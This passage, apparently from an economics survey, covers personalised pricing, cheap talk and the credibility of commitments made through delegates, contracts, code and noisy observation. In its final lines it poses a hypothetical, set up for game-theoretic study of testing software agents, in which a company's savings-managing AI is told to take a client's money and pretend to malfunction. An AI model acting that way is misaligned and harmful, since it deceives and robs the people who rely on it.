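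The buyers can't reproduce this sorting by proving things about their valuations. A buyer with a valuation of 3 would pay only 1 if she shared a group with people who value the good at 1. But any range that includes both 1 and 3 also includes 2, so everyone else could offer the same proof. If they all did, the seller would learn nothing and would charge 2. When valuations run evenly from 0 to 1, the same difficulty limits buyers to the 1/6 that Ali and colleagues found, although a data company could get them 1/4.

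The last row describes buyers who don't yet know exactly what the good is worth to them. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, show that such a buyer is better off not learning that value exactly before the seller names his price.

Suppose eight of the 18 buyers, six with a valuation of $1 and two with a valuation of $2, can't tell which of the two valuations they have. On average the good is worth $1.25 to them, so that is the most they will pay. The seller now charges $1.25 because that earns him $22.50, compared with $20 at a price of $2 and $18 at a price of $3. Everyone buys, and the buyers gain $13.50 in total. Six of them pay 25 cents more than the good turns out to be worth to them, but the other buyers' gains from the low price outweigh these losses.

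If buyers have the right kind of vaguer information about their valuations, the price falls to 1. Their estimates range from 1 to about 2.72, and the share who would pay at least *x* is 1/*x*. As in group A, the seller earns the same at every price in the range. Roesler and Szentes show that the best information for the buyer always has this property and always leads to a sale. When valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this information gives the buyer about 0.30 and the seller about 0.20. In that market, a buyer who knows her valuation gets 0.125, and one with a binding cap of 0.1 gets 0.405.

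A buyer gains from staying partly uninformed only if the seller knows how little she has learned, because he then lowers his price. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes 2021) studies a buyer who pays for information and chooses it without the seller seeing her choice. As the cost of information falls toward zero, the result approaches the worst outcome for both sides that could arise if information were free.

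A buyer can even gain when the seller knows more than she does. *Lemonade from Lemons* (Kartik and Zhong, 2023) describes a buyer who knows nothing about her valuation and a seller who knows only whether it is the lowest possible one. If he charges more than that lowest valuation, she takes the high price as a sign that the good is worth little to her and refuses, so he always charges the lowest valuation. In the market of 18 buyers, this again gives each side 18 dollars. If the lowest valuation were zero, the buyers would get all the gains from trade. But buyers refuse because of what they believe a high price means, and a buyer with a different belief would pay more.

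A seller can also decide how to use the buyer's information before he receives it. Shota Ichihashi studied this case in 2020, using a seller who has several products and needs the buyer's data to recommend the right one. Suppose he has two products, and each has a 40 percent chance of being worth 2 dollars to the buyer and is otherwise worth 1 dollar. If she doesn't tell him which she prefers, he recommends one at random and his best price is 1 dollar, so she gains 40 cents on average. If she does tell him, the recommended product is worth 2 dollars to her 64 percent of the time, so he charges 2 dollars and she gains nothing.

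She therefore has a reason to keep quiet unless he has promised not to use her data to set the price. If he commits in advance to a price just below 2 dollars, she loses nothing by telling him. His average profit rises from 1 dollar to about 1.28, and her gain falls from 40 cents to almost nothing. Ichihashi found that the seller prefers to make this commitment and that it hurts the buyer, even though it appears to protect her.

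### When sellers compete

Ali and colleagues also consider two sellers instead of one, at opposite ends of a street that is, say, two miles long. A buyer who lives somewhere on the street needs one unit from either seller, and each mile she travels costs her a dollar. The goods cost nothing to make.

If the sellers don't know where a buyer lives, each charges 2 dollars. If both know, the farther seller cuts his price to zero to win her, and the nearer one can charge only what she saves by making the shorter trip. A buyer who lives 0.8 miles from one seller and 1.2 miles from the other pays 40 cents. The average price along the street is 1 dollar, half of what the sellers charge when they don't know where buyers live.

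Buyers do better still if they can choose which seller sees their location. Those in the middle mile show it to both. Those within half a mile of a seller show it only to the farther seller, who cuts his price to zero. The nearer seller can infer that such a buyer is close, but not how close, and charges 1 dollar. The average price falls to 75 cents. All-or-nothing disclosure is enough to produce these gains, although it never helps a buyer who faces a monopolist.

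Competing sellers would often prefer to know less about their buyers. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that two sellers who know each buyer's preferences will both personalise their prices, even though together they would earn more if they could commit to charging everyone the same price.

### Several products and random prices

Bergemann and colleagues' result is about a seller with one product. Haghpanah and Siegel (*The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, 2021) found that it fails when the seller's best offer before he learns anything is a menu of several versions of a product.

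Suppose a streaming service offers basic and premium subscriptions that cost it nothing to supply. Half of its customers value basic at 3 dollars and premium at 4, and the other half value them at 4 and 8. The service earns the most by charging 3 dollars for basic and 7 for premium, because at any higher premium price the second group would switch to basic. It then earns an average of 5 dollars per customer. If everyone had premium, the total gain would average 6 dollars per customer, so customers would keep an average of 1 dollar each if the service still earned only 5.

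No way of sorting the customers can achieve this. The service offers premium to everyone in a group at 4 dollars only if at most a quarter of them are keen, and it charges 8 dollars to a group of only keen customers. No matter how a data company combines such groups, the service earns at least 5.33 dollars per customer, so customers gain at most 67 cents, which is still more than the 50 cents they gain without sorting.

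*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, January 2026) makes a smaller correction. Bergemann and colleagues had also claimed that a data company never needs more than one group for each price. In Kuwahara's counterexample, half the buyers value a good at 1 and half at 2, and the seller might toss a coin to choose between charging 1 and 2. To copy this with one group per price, the company would need two groups with the same mix of buyers, but the paper's definition counts those as a single group.

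The main result still holds with one group per price. Every permitted division remains possible unless the seller would already earn the same from the whole market by charging any of the valuations, as with group A. That isn't true of the market of 18 buyers, so the correction doesn't affect that example.

### What happened at ZipRecruiter

Theory allows almost any outcome, so buyers' losses depend on what sellers can do with the data they actually have. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran two pricing experiments in 2015 with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job applicants. The buyers were small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees, and most did not know what others were paying because ZipRecruiter quoted a price only after they had registered.

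In the first experiment, 7,867 prospective customers each saw a price picked at random from ten, ranging from 19 to 399 dollars a month. The usual price was 99 dollars. Dubé and Misra used the responses to estimate how demand varied with the details employers gave when registering, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits they offered. From this they calculated the best single price, 327 dollars, and a personalised price for each employer.

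| Pricing | Expected revenue per prospect | Expected consumer surplus per prospect |
|---|---|---|
| 327 dollars for everyone | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised, no cap | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, capped at 499 dollars | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so its revenue was close to its profit. Uncapped personalised prices would have raised profit by 19 percent and lowered consumer surplus by 25 percent. In dollars, employers would have lost about three times what ZipRecruiter gained. Even so, 63 percent of them would have paid less than 327 dollars. The losses would have fallen on a minority with high valuations, some of whom would have faced prices in the thousands. Small businesses with part-time staff tended to gain, while larger employers that offered generous benefits tended to lose.

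Under personalised prices, the 63 percent would have paid less than under the best single price, but more than the 99 dollars ZipRecruiter had been charging, because every personalised price was above that. The company did not need personal data to learn that 99 dollars was too low. The random prices in the experiment had shown how many customers it would keep at a higher price, so a month after the experiment it raised its price for everyone to 249 dollars.

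The second experiment tested the recommendations on new prospects. ZipRecruiter quoted some of them $99, some $249, and the rest a personalised price of at most $499. Average revenue per prospect was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249, and $41.59 with personalised prices. Personalised prices beat the $249 price by about as much as the model had predicted, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.069). The consumer surplus figures can't be checked in the same way, since they depend on the estimated demand curve, including its shape at prices nobody had been offered.

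Dubé and Misra then calculated what would have happened if ZipRecruiter had used only some of its data, trying 62 combinations of six kinds of information. Every combination raised profit and lowered consumer surplus compared with the best single price. Even the combination that was best for buyers left them with 87 percent of the surplus they had under the single price. Bergemann and colleagues had shown that some way of grouping these customers would make them better off, but the data from ZipRecruiter's registration form did not produce such a grouping, and a company that sets prices to maximize profit has no reason to look for one.

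The data also fell far short of revealing valuations. Even with all six kinds of information, personalised pricing yielded only 30 percent of the profit ZipRecruiter could have made if it had known exactly what each employer would pay.

### Rules on personalised prices

Each side of the policy debate relies on one end of this range. An article in The Sling argues that personalised pricing can't benefit buyers, because someone who is willing to pay $2.65 for a dozen eggs and is charged $2.65 is no better off than if she had kept her money. That is correct if the seller knows her valuation exactly. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, replies that real sellers' data is too poor to price this precisely, and that personalised prices work more like discounts for price-sensitive customers. ZipRecruiter's data was poor, and most employers would have got something like a discount from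 the best single price. But CCIA's comparison leaves out the fact that employers as a group would still have lost.

Some laws require sellers to tell buyers when a price is personalised. Since 2022, European Union rules have required this of online traders that personalise prices by automated means. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a notice beside the price when an algorithm has set it using the customer's personal data. A buyer who sees such a notice may decide to look elsewhere, which helps her if there is another seller. If there isn't, she learns that the seller used her data to set the price, but not how, and the price stays the same.

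Other rules give buyers control over the data. Dubé and Misra note that the European Union's data protection regulation may require a buyer's consent before a seller can personalise her price. They also found that restricting data can hurt buyers. If ZipRecruiter could have set prices using only the benefits an employer offered, consumer surplus would have been almost a dollar lower per prospect than if it had also known the type of company and the number of jobs to fill. But letting it know the job category or the state made employers worse off. A regulator would have to know which data help buyers and which hurt them, and this could differ for every seller.

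The $499 price cap helped buyers far more than any of the restrictions on data. It cut their loss from 25 percent to 2 percent and still left ZipRecruiter with 8 percent more profit than the best single price. The company's managers chose the cap without being asked to by a regulator, because they worried that higher prices would damage goodwill.

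## When is an announced policy believed?

In the 100-dollar ultimatum game, a responder gets 99 dollars if the proposer believes she will refuse anything less, so she wants him to believe it whatever her real threshold is. A responder who would settle for 20 dollars can say "99 or nothing" as easily as one who means it. The proposer therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the offer he would have made without it.

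In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015) describe the same problem for a seller who insists on "forty-two dollars and not a penny less". They argue that buyers can believe claims of strength only if some sellers have a reason to admit weakness. Some sellers do admit it, such as rug shops that advertise they are going out of business and car dealers that announce they have to clear their stock.

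### When talk carries information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the general principle with a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that must choose a job for her. If Sally would be miserable in a job too hard for her, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing about her ability from what she says. A responder announcing a threshold is in this second position.

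In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the cases in between. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and Sally would like the firm to overestimate hers by 0.1. She can convey her ability roughly but not exactly. If the firm believed an exact figure, she would add 0.1 to her true ability, and if it subtracted 0.1 from every claim, she would add 0.2.

Suppose Sally calls her ability "low" if it is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The firm then estimates it at 0.15 or 0.65, the averages of the two groups. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants the firm to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from both. As long as errors of the same size in either direction are equally bad for her, she prefers to say "low" when her ability is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. More generally, if she wants to exaggerate by *b*, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is 0.25,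 and for any *b* at or above that value, the firm learns nothing from what she says.

Even where talk could be informative, there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores it. Farrell and Rabin find that equilibrium absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. They also cite a 1995 experiment in which bargainers who could talk achieved more of the possible gains from trade than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theory allows. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

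### Talking before a posted price

A buyer and a seller could both gain if the buyer revealed a little about her valuation before the seller set his price. In an example from *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026), 5 percent of buyers value a good at 100 dollars, 30 percent at 50 and the rest at 10. The good costs the seller nothing with 60 percent probability and 40 dollars otherwise, and only he knows which. Without communication, he asks for 50 dollars at either cost.

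The buyer now proposes a code in which she says "A" if her valuation is $100 or $10, and "B" if it is $50. After "A", the seller's best price is $100 if his cost is $40, and $10 if his cost is zero. After "B", his best price is $50. If the buyer keeps to the code, the seller's average profit rises from $11.90 to $15.60 and her average gain rises from $2.50 to $2.70.

But a buyer who values the good at 50 dollars gains nothing by saying "B" and would gain 24 dollars on average by saying "A". The seller foresees this, ignores what she says and asks for 50 dollars again. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that talk can't help either side when one seller offers one good to one buyer at a posted price, however many messages they exchange first. The code would work if the buyer could commit to using it.

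Talk can help when the buyer has something to say besides how much she would pay. In another of their examples, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, that cost him 30 dollars. Half the buyers are "sticklers", who would pay 40 for a car in their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest are "enthusiasts", who would pay 48 for their favourite colour and 46 for the other. Each colour is equally popular in both groups. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer announces the car's colour and charges 46, so he sells only to enthusiasts.

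If the buyer names her favourite colour before she learns which car the seller has, he charges 40 dollars if the colours match and 46 if they don't. His average profit rises from 8 dollars to 9, and her average gain rises from 50 cents to 2 dollars. An enthusiast gains nothing by naming the wrong colour, because she buys in either case and the lie would only swap the prices, so that she would pay 46 for her favourite and 40 for the other.

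### Price against the chance of a sale

A seller may also admit weakness because he would rather sell soon than hold out for a high price. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents an early model of talk in negotiations based on this trade-off.

Suppose sellers who call themselves "firm" have a 30 percent chance of selling at 100 dollars, and those who call themselves "eager" have a 50 percent chance of selling at 80 dollars. A seller who values the good at 20 dollars gains an average of 24 dollars by claiming to be firm and 30 by claiming to be eager. A seller who values it at 60 dollars gains 12 by claiming to be firm and 10 by claiming to be eager. Each does best by telling the truth, so buyers can believe both. A responder in the ultimatum game faces no such trade-off between better terms and a better chance of a deal, because the proposer makes her an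 offer whatever she says.

Backus and colleagues found this pattern on eBay, where sellers can list an item at a fixed price and invite offers. They studied 10.5 million listings of collectibles, priced between $50 and $550, from June 2012 to May 2013. Sellers often chose multiples of $100, although a slightly different price would have brought higher offers. The researchers argue that buyers take a round price as a sign that the seller is willing to accept less.

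| | Average listing | Effect of a round price |
|---|---|---|
| First offer arrives after | 28 days | 6 to 11 days sooner |
| Item sells after | 39 days | 10 to 14 days sooner |
| Chance of sale within 60 days | about 20% | 3 to 6 percentage points higher |

Sellers who listed at round prices received offers 8 to 12 percent lower. For listings at 100 dollars, the first offer and the final price were both about 5 dollars lower than for similar listings at nearby prices.

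The sellers' later behaviour matched the signal. Those who listed at round prices were more likely to accept an offer of a given size, and made lower counteroffers when they refused. Buyers also clicked on round-priced items more often in search results, before reading the full descriptions.

Round-priced items might be worse in ways that buyers notice and the data don't record. To check this, Backus and colleagues used British listings that American shoppers could also see. An item listed at £100 looked round to a British buyer, but the American search page showed a dollar price that wasn't round. If poor quality explained the low offers, buyers from both countries should have lowered their offers equally, but the British lowered theirs by about £2 more. That difference is smaller than the effect in the main data, but it probably understates the signal, since Americans saw the price in pounds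 once they opened the listing.

The evidence from house sales is weaker. Homes in Illinois listed at multiples of 50,000 dollars sold for about 0.15 percent (roughly 600 dollars) less than other homes, and the difference was statistically significant only after controlling for differences between estate agents.

A precise price on eBay can persuade buyers that the seller is in no hurry, but it doesn't prevent him from accepting less. Similarly, a responder who wants 99 dollars needs to do more than convince the proposer that she is patient, because she could still accept less.

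### What a proof has to cover

A proposer who reads the rule "refuse less than 80" has several reasons to doubt it. The responder may be using a different rule by the time his offer arrives. She may start with this rule but change it once she sees that he has offered only 30. Or she may keep the rule but have a private arrangement with someone else that makes it harmless for her to break.

These doubts already arise when people bargain through human delegates. Stackelberg's leader gained by visibly committing to produce 60 units, and a firm's owner could make that commitment through a contract that rewards her manager for producing them.

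If the contract is secret, the rival can't respond to it. He also knows that if he cut his output, she would privately tell her manager to produce less than 60. So each firm produces 40 units and earns 1,600 dollars, as it would without contracts. In 1991 Michael Katz showed that, in the basic case, secret contracts can only produce outcomes that are Nash equilibria of the game the players would have played themselves.

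Secret instructions can still matter in the ultimatum game, because every division is a Nash equilibrium. If the proposer expects the delegate to refuse any offer below 60, he offers 60, and the responder has no reason to give her delegate a different instruction. But she can't create that expectation by writing a contract the proposer never sees.

Owners can achieve more with visible contracts when both sides use them. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed, also in 1991, that owners who can see each other's contracts with their delegates can reach cooperative outcomes they could not sustain by playing for themselves. For the two firms, such an outcome would be 30 units each, and each firm would earn 1,800 dollars.

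A public contract is weak if its signers can revise it in secret. Suppose the responder's delegate has put down a $30 deposit, which he loses if he accepts less than $80, and the proposer offers $50. If the deposit would go to the responder, she can secretly promise to return it, and the delegate accepts.

If the deposit would go to a charity, she can repay the delegate's 30 dollars out of the 50 and keep 20. A proposer who suspects this needs to offer only slightly more than 30. With a deposit of 100 dollars, no offer below 80 would cover the loss, so a private promise to the delegate no longer helps her, and she would need a secret deal with the charity instead.

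### Code, chips and smart contracts

If the responder delegates to a program, she can publish its code, but the proposer can't tell from the code whether that program will answer his offer. She could run an altered copy, or overrule the program by hand after a low offer.

Hardware attestation lets the proposer check for altered copies. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. The proposer compares this with the fingerprint he computes from the published code. If they match, he knows that the chip has loaded the published code, provided he trusts the manufacturer and nobody has extracted the key.

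The proposer still doesn't know whether the responder can switch off the chip and answer him herself. To rule that out, she has to give the program sole control of something the deal requires, such as the account that will receive his money.

A smart contract can provide this kind of control. It is a program that can hold money and runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The responder could deposit 100 dollars in a smart contract that destroys the money if she accepts less than 80. The proposer can see the deposit and the rule. The responder can't change either unless the program allows changes, so the proposer should check whether it does.

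But a smart contract can respond only to what appears on the ledger. The proposer could offer her 80 dollars on the ledger if she agrees to pay him back 50 elsewhere. She would rather have the remaining 30 than nothing. Her promise to repay him is not credible on its own, because once she has the 80 dollars she would prefer to keep it all. A second smart contract could enforce the repayment, though, and the first would then no longer protect her threshold.

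### Proving a rule without showing it

Publishing a rule may reveal more than its owner wants. For example, a buyer may work out a seller's cost from the seller's price. One remedy is to leave the rule with a trusted person. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* recounts how Goethe tried this when he wanted to know what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He left a secret price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid was at least as high as the secret price, the publisher would pay the secret price, so he had no reason to bid less than the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

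In the paper, Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski show how to do without the lawyer. In their simplest example, a seller commits to a price that he can't later change and the buyer can't see. He writes the price in binary and publishes one number for each digit. To compute each number, he raises a public base to a secret power and takes the remainder after dividing by a public prime. He uses one base for a 0 and another for a 1.

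With bases 2 and 3 and the prime 23, a seller who wants to commit to a price of 2 dollars, or 10 in binary, might choose 3⁴ for the 1 and 2⁵ for the 0. He divides the results, 81 and 32, by 23 and publishes the remainders, 12 and 9. The buyer can't read the price from these numbers, because 12 is also the remainder of 2¹⁰ and 9 is also 3², so either number could stand for either digit.

With such small numbers, the seller can also cheat. He could later present the 9 as 3² and claim that his price was 11 in binary, or 3 dollars. If the prime is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to find the second exponent, so he can't change his price.

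The buyer then states her valuation. If it is at least as high as the price, the two trade at that price. If it is lower, the seller gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the price is above her valuation, which reveals nothing else about the price. The calculations can run on a smartwatch and need no blockchain.

Canetti and his co-authors prove that a seller can run any selling procedure in this way. The seller can also prove facts about the hidden rule before anyone uses it, for example that buyers can't gain by misstating their valuations. The guarantees assume that certain calculations are too hard to carry out, which is the same kind of assumption that encryption in web browsers relies on.

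If the seller departs from his hidden price, the buyer's check fails and she knows he cheated, but someone still has to punish him. She also has to tell him her valuation, which he could use in a later sale.

A responder in the ultimatum game could prove that her threshold is at least 80 without revealing the exact figure. Hiding the whole rule would defeat her purpose, since the proposer can't meet a threshold he doesn't know.

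### Promises that others can check afterwards

A proposer may not need to inspect the responder's agent if he can count on someone to punish her for breaking her word. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a commitment "ex post verifiable" if others can tell from what happened in the game whether a player kept it. A responder who promised to refuse less than 80 and then accepts 50 has visibly broken her promise. A court could enforce a contract containing that promise, or she might lose her reputation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think outside enforcement of any kind is nearly impossible without ex post verifiability.

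Some policies are hard to check in this way. If a responder promises to refuse low offers half the time, an observer can't tell from a single acceptance whether she kept her promise. She can solve this by tying her answer to a public coin toss. It is harder to verify that she has given her delegate particular goals, because an observer would have to understand how the delegate makes decisions. That may be possible for some software, but not for decisions people make in their heads.

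Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for checkable promises that make every player better off, no matter how they would have played without the promises. In their main example, two countries both claim a newly navigable seaway. Each can send its navy or rely on diplomacy. If only one sends its navy, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight a costly war.

The countries agree to write down their choices instead of acting on them, and to settle the dispute by a lottery that depends on what they wrote. If only one wrote "navy", the lottery gives it an average of 5 and the other an average of 2. The other results, including war, also improve for both. Neither country has to reveal how it makes its choice, and outsiders can check that both have honoured the lottery. The argument depends on the countries writing down what they would otherwise have done, which is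 plausible because the results rank in the same order under the new payoffs.

### Hidden options

Even a verified commitment may cover only part of what the person making it can do. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, studied this problem for commitments about evidence rather than offers. Someone publicly commits to running a test and publishing the result, but can also run more tests in private and publish only the results that help. Drug companies are in this position when they register some trials in advance and run others after a drug is approved.

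The paper's introductory example can be retold as a sale. A buyer will pay 3 dollars for an item if she thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be good, 2 dollars if she puts the chance between one-third and two-thirds, and nothing if she puts it lower. After the seller's public test, she puts the chance at one-half. If she took this result at face value, she would pay 2 dollars. But a seller who can run another test could then run it secretly and show her the result only if it was good, which would raise the price to 3 dollars. She therefore has reason to distrust a seller who shows her nothing more, even if he had no other test to run.

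Hidden tests do no harm if the public test has already convinced the buyer that the item has a three-quarters chance of being good, because she then pays the full 3 dollars and the seller gains nothing from more evidence. They also do no harm if she knows exactly how many he can run. If he can run two, for example, he can prove that he is hiding nothing by running two uninformative tests and publishing both results. Dai and colleagues show that the seller's commitment loses value in every equilibrium when he could still gain from more evidence after his best public test and the buyer is unsure enough about how many tests he can run.

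A responder with a verified agent has a similar problem if the proposer doesn't know what other agents or accounts she has. An agent that provably refuses less than 80 dollars won't convince him if he suspects that she has another agent that would accept 20. If he knows that only one account can receive the money, she can convince him by putting that account under the first agent's control.

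## What changes when seeing the policy is noisy or costly?

Von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee for leaders assumes that the follower sees the commitment exactly and at no cost. In practice, a proposer may misread the responder's rule or have to pay a programmer to read it. Either problem can eliminate the advantage of committing, even if the error is rare or the fee is small.

### A one percent chance of error

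Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, claimed that a leader loses her whole advantage with "even a slight amount of noise" in what the follower sees. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example by computer. The leader and the follower each choose S or C, and each payoff pair lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
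|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader's move. The leader earns one more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so if they move at the same time, both play C and each get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose he sees only a signal of her move, and the signal is right 99 percent of the time. If he is certain that she plays S, he takes a signal of C for an error and plays S anyway. She could then switch to C and get 6, so he can't be certain of S in equilibrium. If he is certain that she plays C, he takes a signal of S for an error and plays C, so C is her best move. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore the one where both play C. The same argument works even if the signal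 is wrong only once in a million.

Stackelberg's leading firm has this problem too. If the rival is sure the leader will produce 60 units, it produces 30 whatever the reports say, and the leader would then rather cut back to 45. Each firm ends up producing 40 units, as it would without commitment.

The ultimatum game is different because "offer 99" and "refuse less than 99" are already an equilibrium when the players move at the same time. As long as the follower always has a single best response, the pure-strategy equilibria with noise are exactly those of the simultaneous game. This one survives because a proposer who is sure the threshold is 99 offers 99 whatever he reads, and the responder gains nothing by lowering it. But she can no longer choose which equilibrium they reach. If he is sure that her threshold is 50, he takes a reading of 99 for a mistake and offers 50, so a responder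 who has bound herself to 99 gets nothing.

### How randomising restores the advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on ignoring mixed strategies. If the leader in Bagwell's example plays S 99 percent of the time, a signal of C is as likely to be wrong as right, because mistaken and correct signals of C each occur about once in a hundred rounds. A follower who sees C has no reason to prefer either move, so he may as well play S about half the time.

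The leader now has nothing to gain by playing C more often, because S nearly always gets her 5, while C gets her 6 or 4 with about equal chances. This is an equilibrium in which she averages 4.99, almost as much as with a perfect signal. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists whenever the signal is right at least 75 percent of the time.

There are two other equilibria when the signal is 99 percent accurate. In one, both players always play C. In the other, the leader plays S only 1 percent of the time and averages a payoff of 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the equilibrium close to full commitment, but the leader can't force the follower to expect it.

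*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the analysis to any number of players. Unless payoffs happen to tie, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a small amount of noise.

Commitment may also survive if leaders differ from one another. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, examined leaders who know something about themselves that the follower doesn't. Suppose one leader in ten gains so much from C that she always plays it, one in ten always plays S for a similar reason, and the rest have the payoffs in the table. Even if all the ordinary leaders play S, a surprising signal of C is right about 92 percent of the time, so the follower responds with C instead of dismissing it. An ordinary leader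 then averages 4.98 by playing S and 4.02 by playing C, so she plays S without randomising, and this is the only equilibrium.

Responders' thresholds also vary, at least in the laboratory. A proposer who reads an unusual threshold therefore has some reason to believe it.

### What players did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with 120 economics students in Berlin, using payoffs with the same structure as his. If both players chose S, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If both chose C, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. The students played five rounds, each against a new opponent. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose S.

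| Round | No errors | 1 percent errors | 10 percent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

With 1 percent errors, 19 of the 20 leaders chose S in the last round, and 18 of their followers matched them. With 10 percent errors, most leaders began with C, as Bagwell's argument suggests, but switched to S with experience. The journal version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, which covers four versions of the game, also found no support for his claim among experienced players.

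By the end, leaders whose moves were perfectly visible chose S less often than those whose moves were misreported 1 percent of the time. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since the game without noise was so simple that some students tried something different. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a little noise doesn't destroy commitment than that it has no effect on it.

### Paying to look

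A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to bear the cost of looking, but if he doesn't look, the leader has no reason to do what he expects. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking gives both players the same equilibrium payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't see the leader's move.

Suppose that, in the example of the two firms, the follower has to pay 10 dollars to learn the leader's output. However likely the leader thinks he is to look, a single level of output earns her the most, so she doesn't randomise. He can work out that level himself, so he never pays to look. The leader therefore gains nothing by producing more than usual, and both firms produce 40 units.

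In Bagwell's example, the leader can keep her full advantage by leaving the follower uncertain, even if looking at her move lowers his payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, she plays S 90 percent of the time, and he looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. Looking gains him 1 whenever she has played C, or 0.1 on average, which exactly offsets the loss from looking. She gets 5 if she plays S. If she plays C, she gets 4 when he looks and 6 when he doesn't, which also averages 5.

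The advantage also returns if people make mistakes. In a quantal-response equilibrium, players sometimes choose an inferior move, and do so more often when it lowers their payoff only slightly. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that commitment regains its value under this assumption, since a follower then always has something to learn by looking.

Luck can have a similar effect. *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (Morgan and Vardy, 2007) compares two kinds of competition in which one side moves first. The leader's commitment loses all its value if the follower can pay to see how hard she has worked, but keeps its value if he can pay to see how effective her work has been. One likely reason is that he can predict her effort but not how well it turned out.

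### Learning a random policy from a few moves

A randomised policy is harder to observe than a fixed one, because a single move doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) studied a leader who is firmly committed to her probabilities and a follower who has to estimate them from a limited number of her past moves. He estimates each move's probability as its share of the moves he has seen, and plays his best response to those estimates.

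Noisy observation can hurt a leader whose commitment is too close to the point where the follower changes his response. In Conitzer's game, described earlier, the leader earns most by playing up with a probability just below one half, because the follower switches from right to left once it goes above one half. If she plays up 49.9 percent of the time and he has seen 11 of her moves, he will have seen more ups than downs in almost half of all cases. He then plays left and she loses 2.

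The table shows her average payoff for several commitments.

| Probability of up | Follower knows it exactly | Follower has seen 101 moves | Follower has seen 11 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 2.50 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 2.40 | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The commitment that is best under exact observation is the worst of the four when the follower has to estimate it, and even 101 observations barely raise its payoff. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, a leader who should earn 1/2 earns about 0. They prove that part of the loss remains after the follower sees any finite number of moves if the leader has two moves, would ideally randomise between them, and faces a sudden drop in payoff at the ideal probability.

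The leader can recover most of it by leaving a safety margin, which can shrink as the follower observes more. Muthukumar and Sahai give a general method for choosing the margin and prove that the leader's payoff then approaches what she would earn under exact observation. They also find that she can sometimes do better by being misread when the follower has few observations, but the most she could gain this way shrinks toward zero as the number of observations grows.

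They also simulated random games in which a defender chooses which of five targets to protect and an attacker chooses which to attack. The defender's ideal commitment did much worse on average than the versions with a safety margin, even when the attacker had seen a great many moves.

This kind of uncertainty doesn't hurt a leader who doesn't randomise, because every move the follower sees is the one she has committed to. If the players' interests are strictly opposed, the follower's misreading her policy can't hurt her and may help her, since his best response to her true policy is the worst one for her. In one such game, she earns 1/2 on average when he knows her probabilities and 3/4 when he has seen only one move.

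### Testing an agent before trusting it

Someone who can run a copy of a software agent may be able to learn which move it will make this time, not just how often it makes each move. Kovařík and colleagues model this as a simulation game. One player, the simulator, can pay a cost *c* to learn the other's actual move before choosing her own, and then plays her best response. The other player doesn't know whether she has paid to learn his move.

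Their main example is the company described earlier, whose AI manages people's savings. The client has $100,000. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and the company split. If the company has instructed it to defect, it takes all $150,000 and pretends to malfunction. The client can also walk out, and then neither side gains or loses anything.

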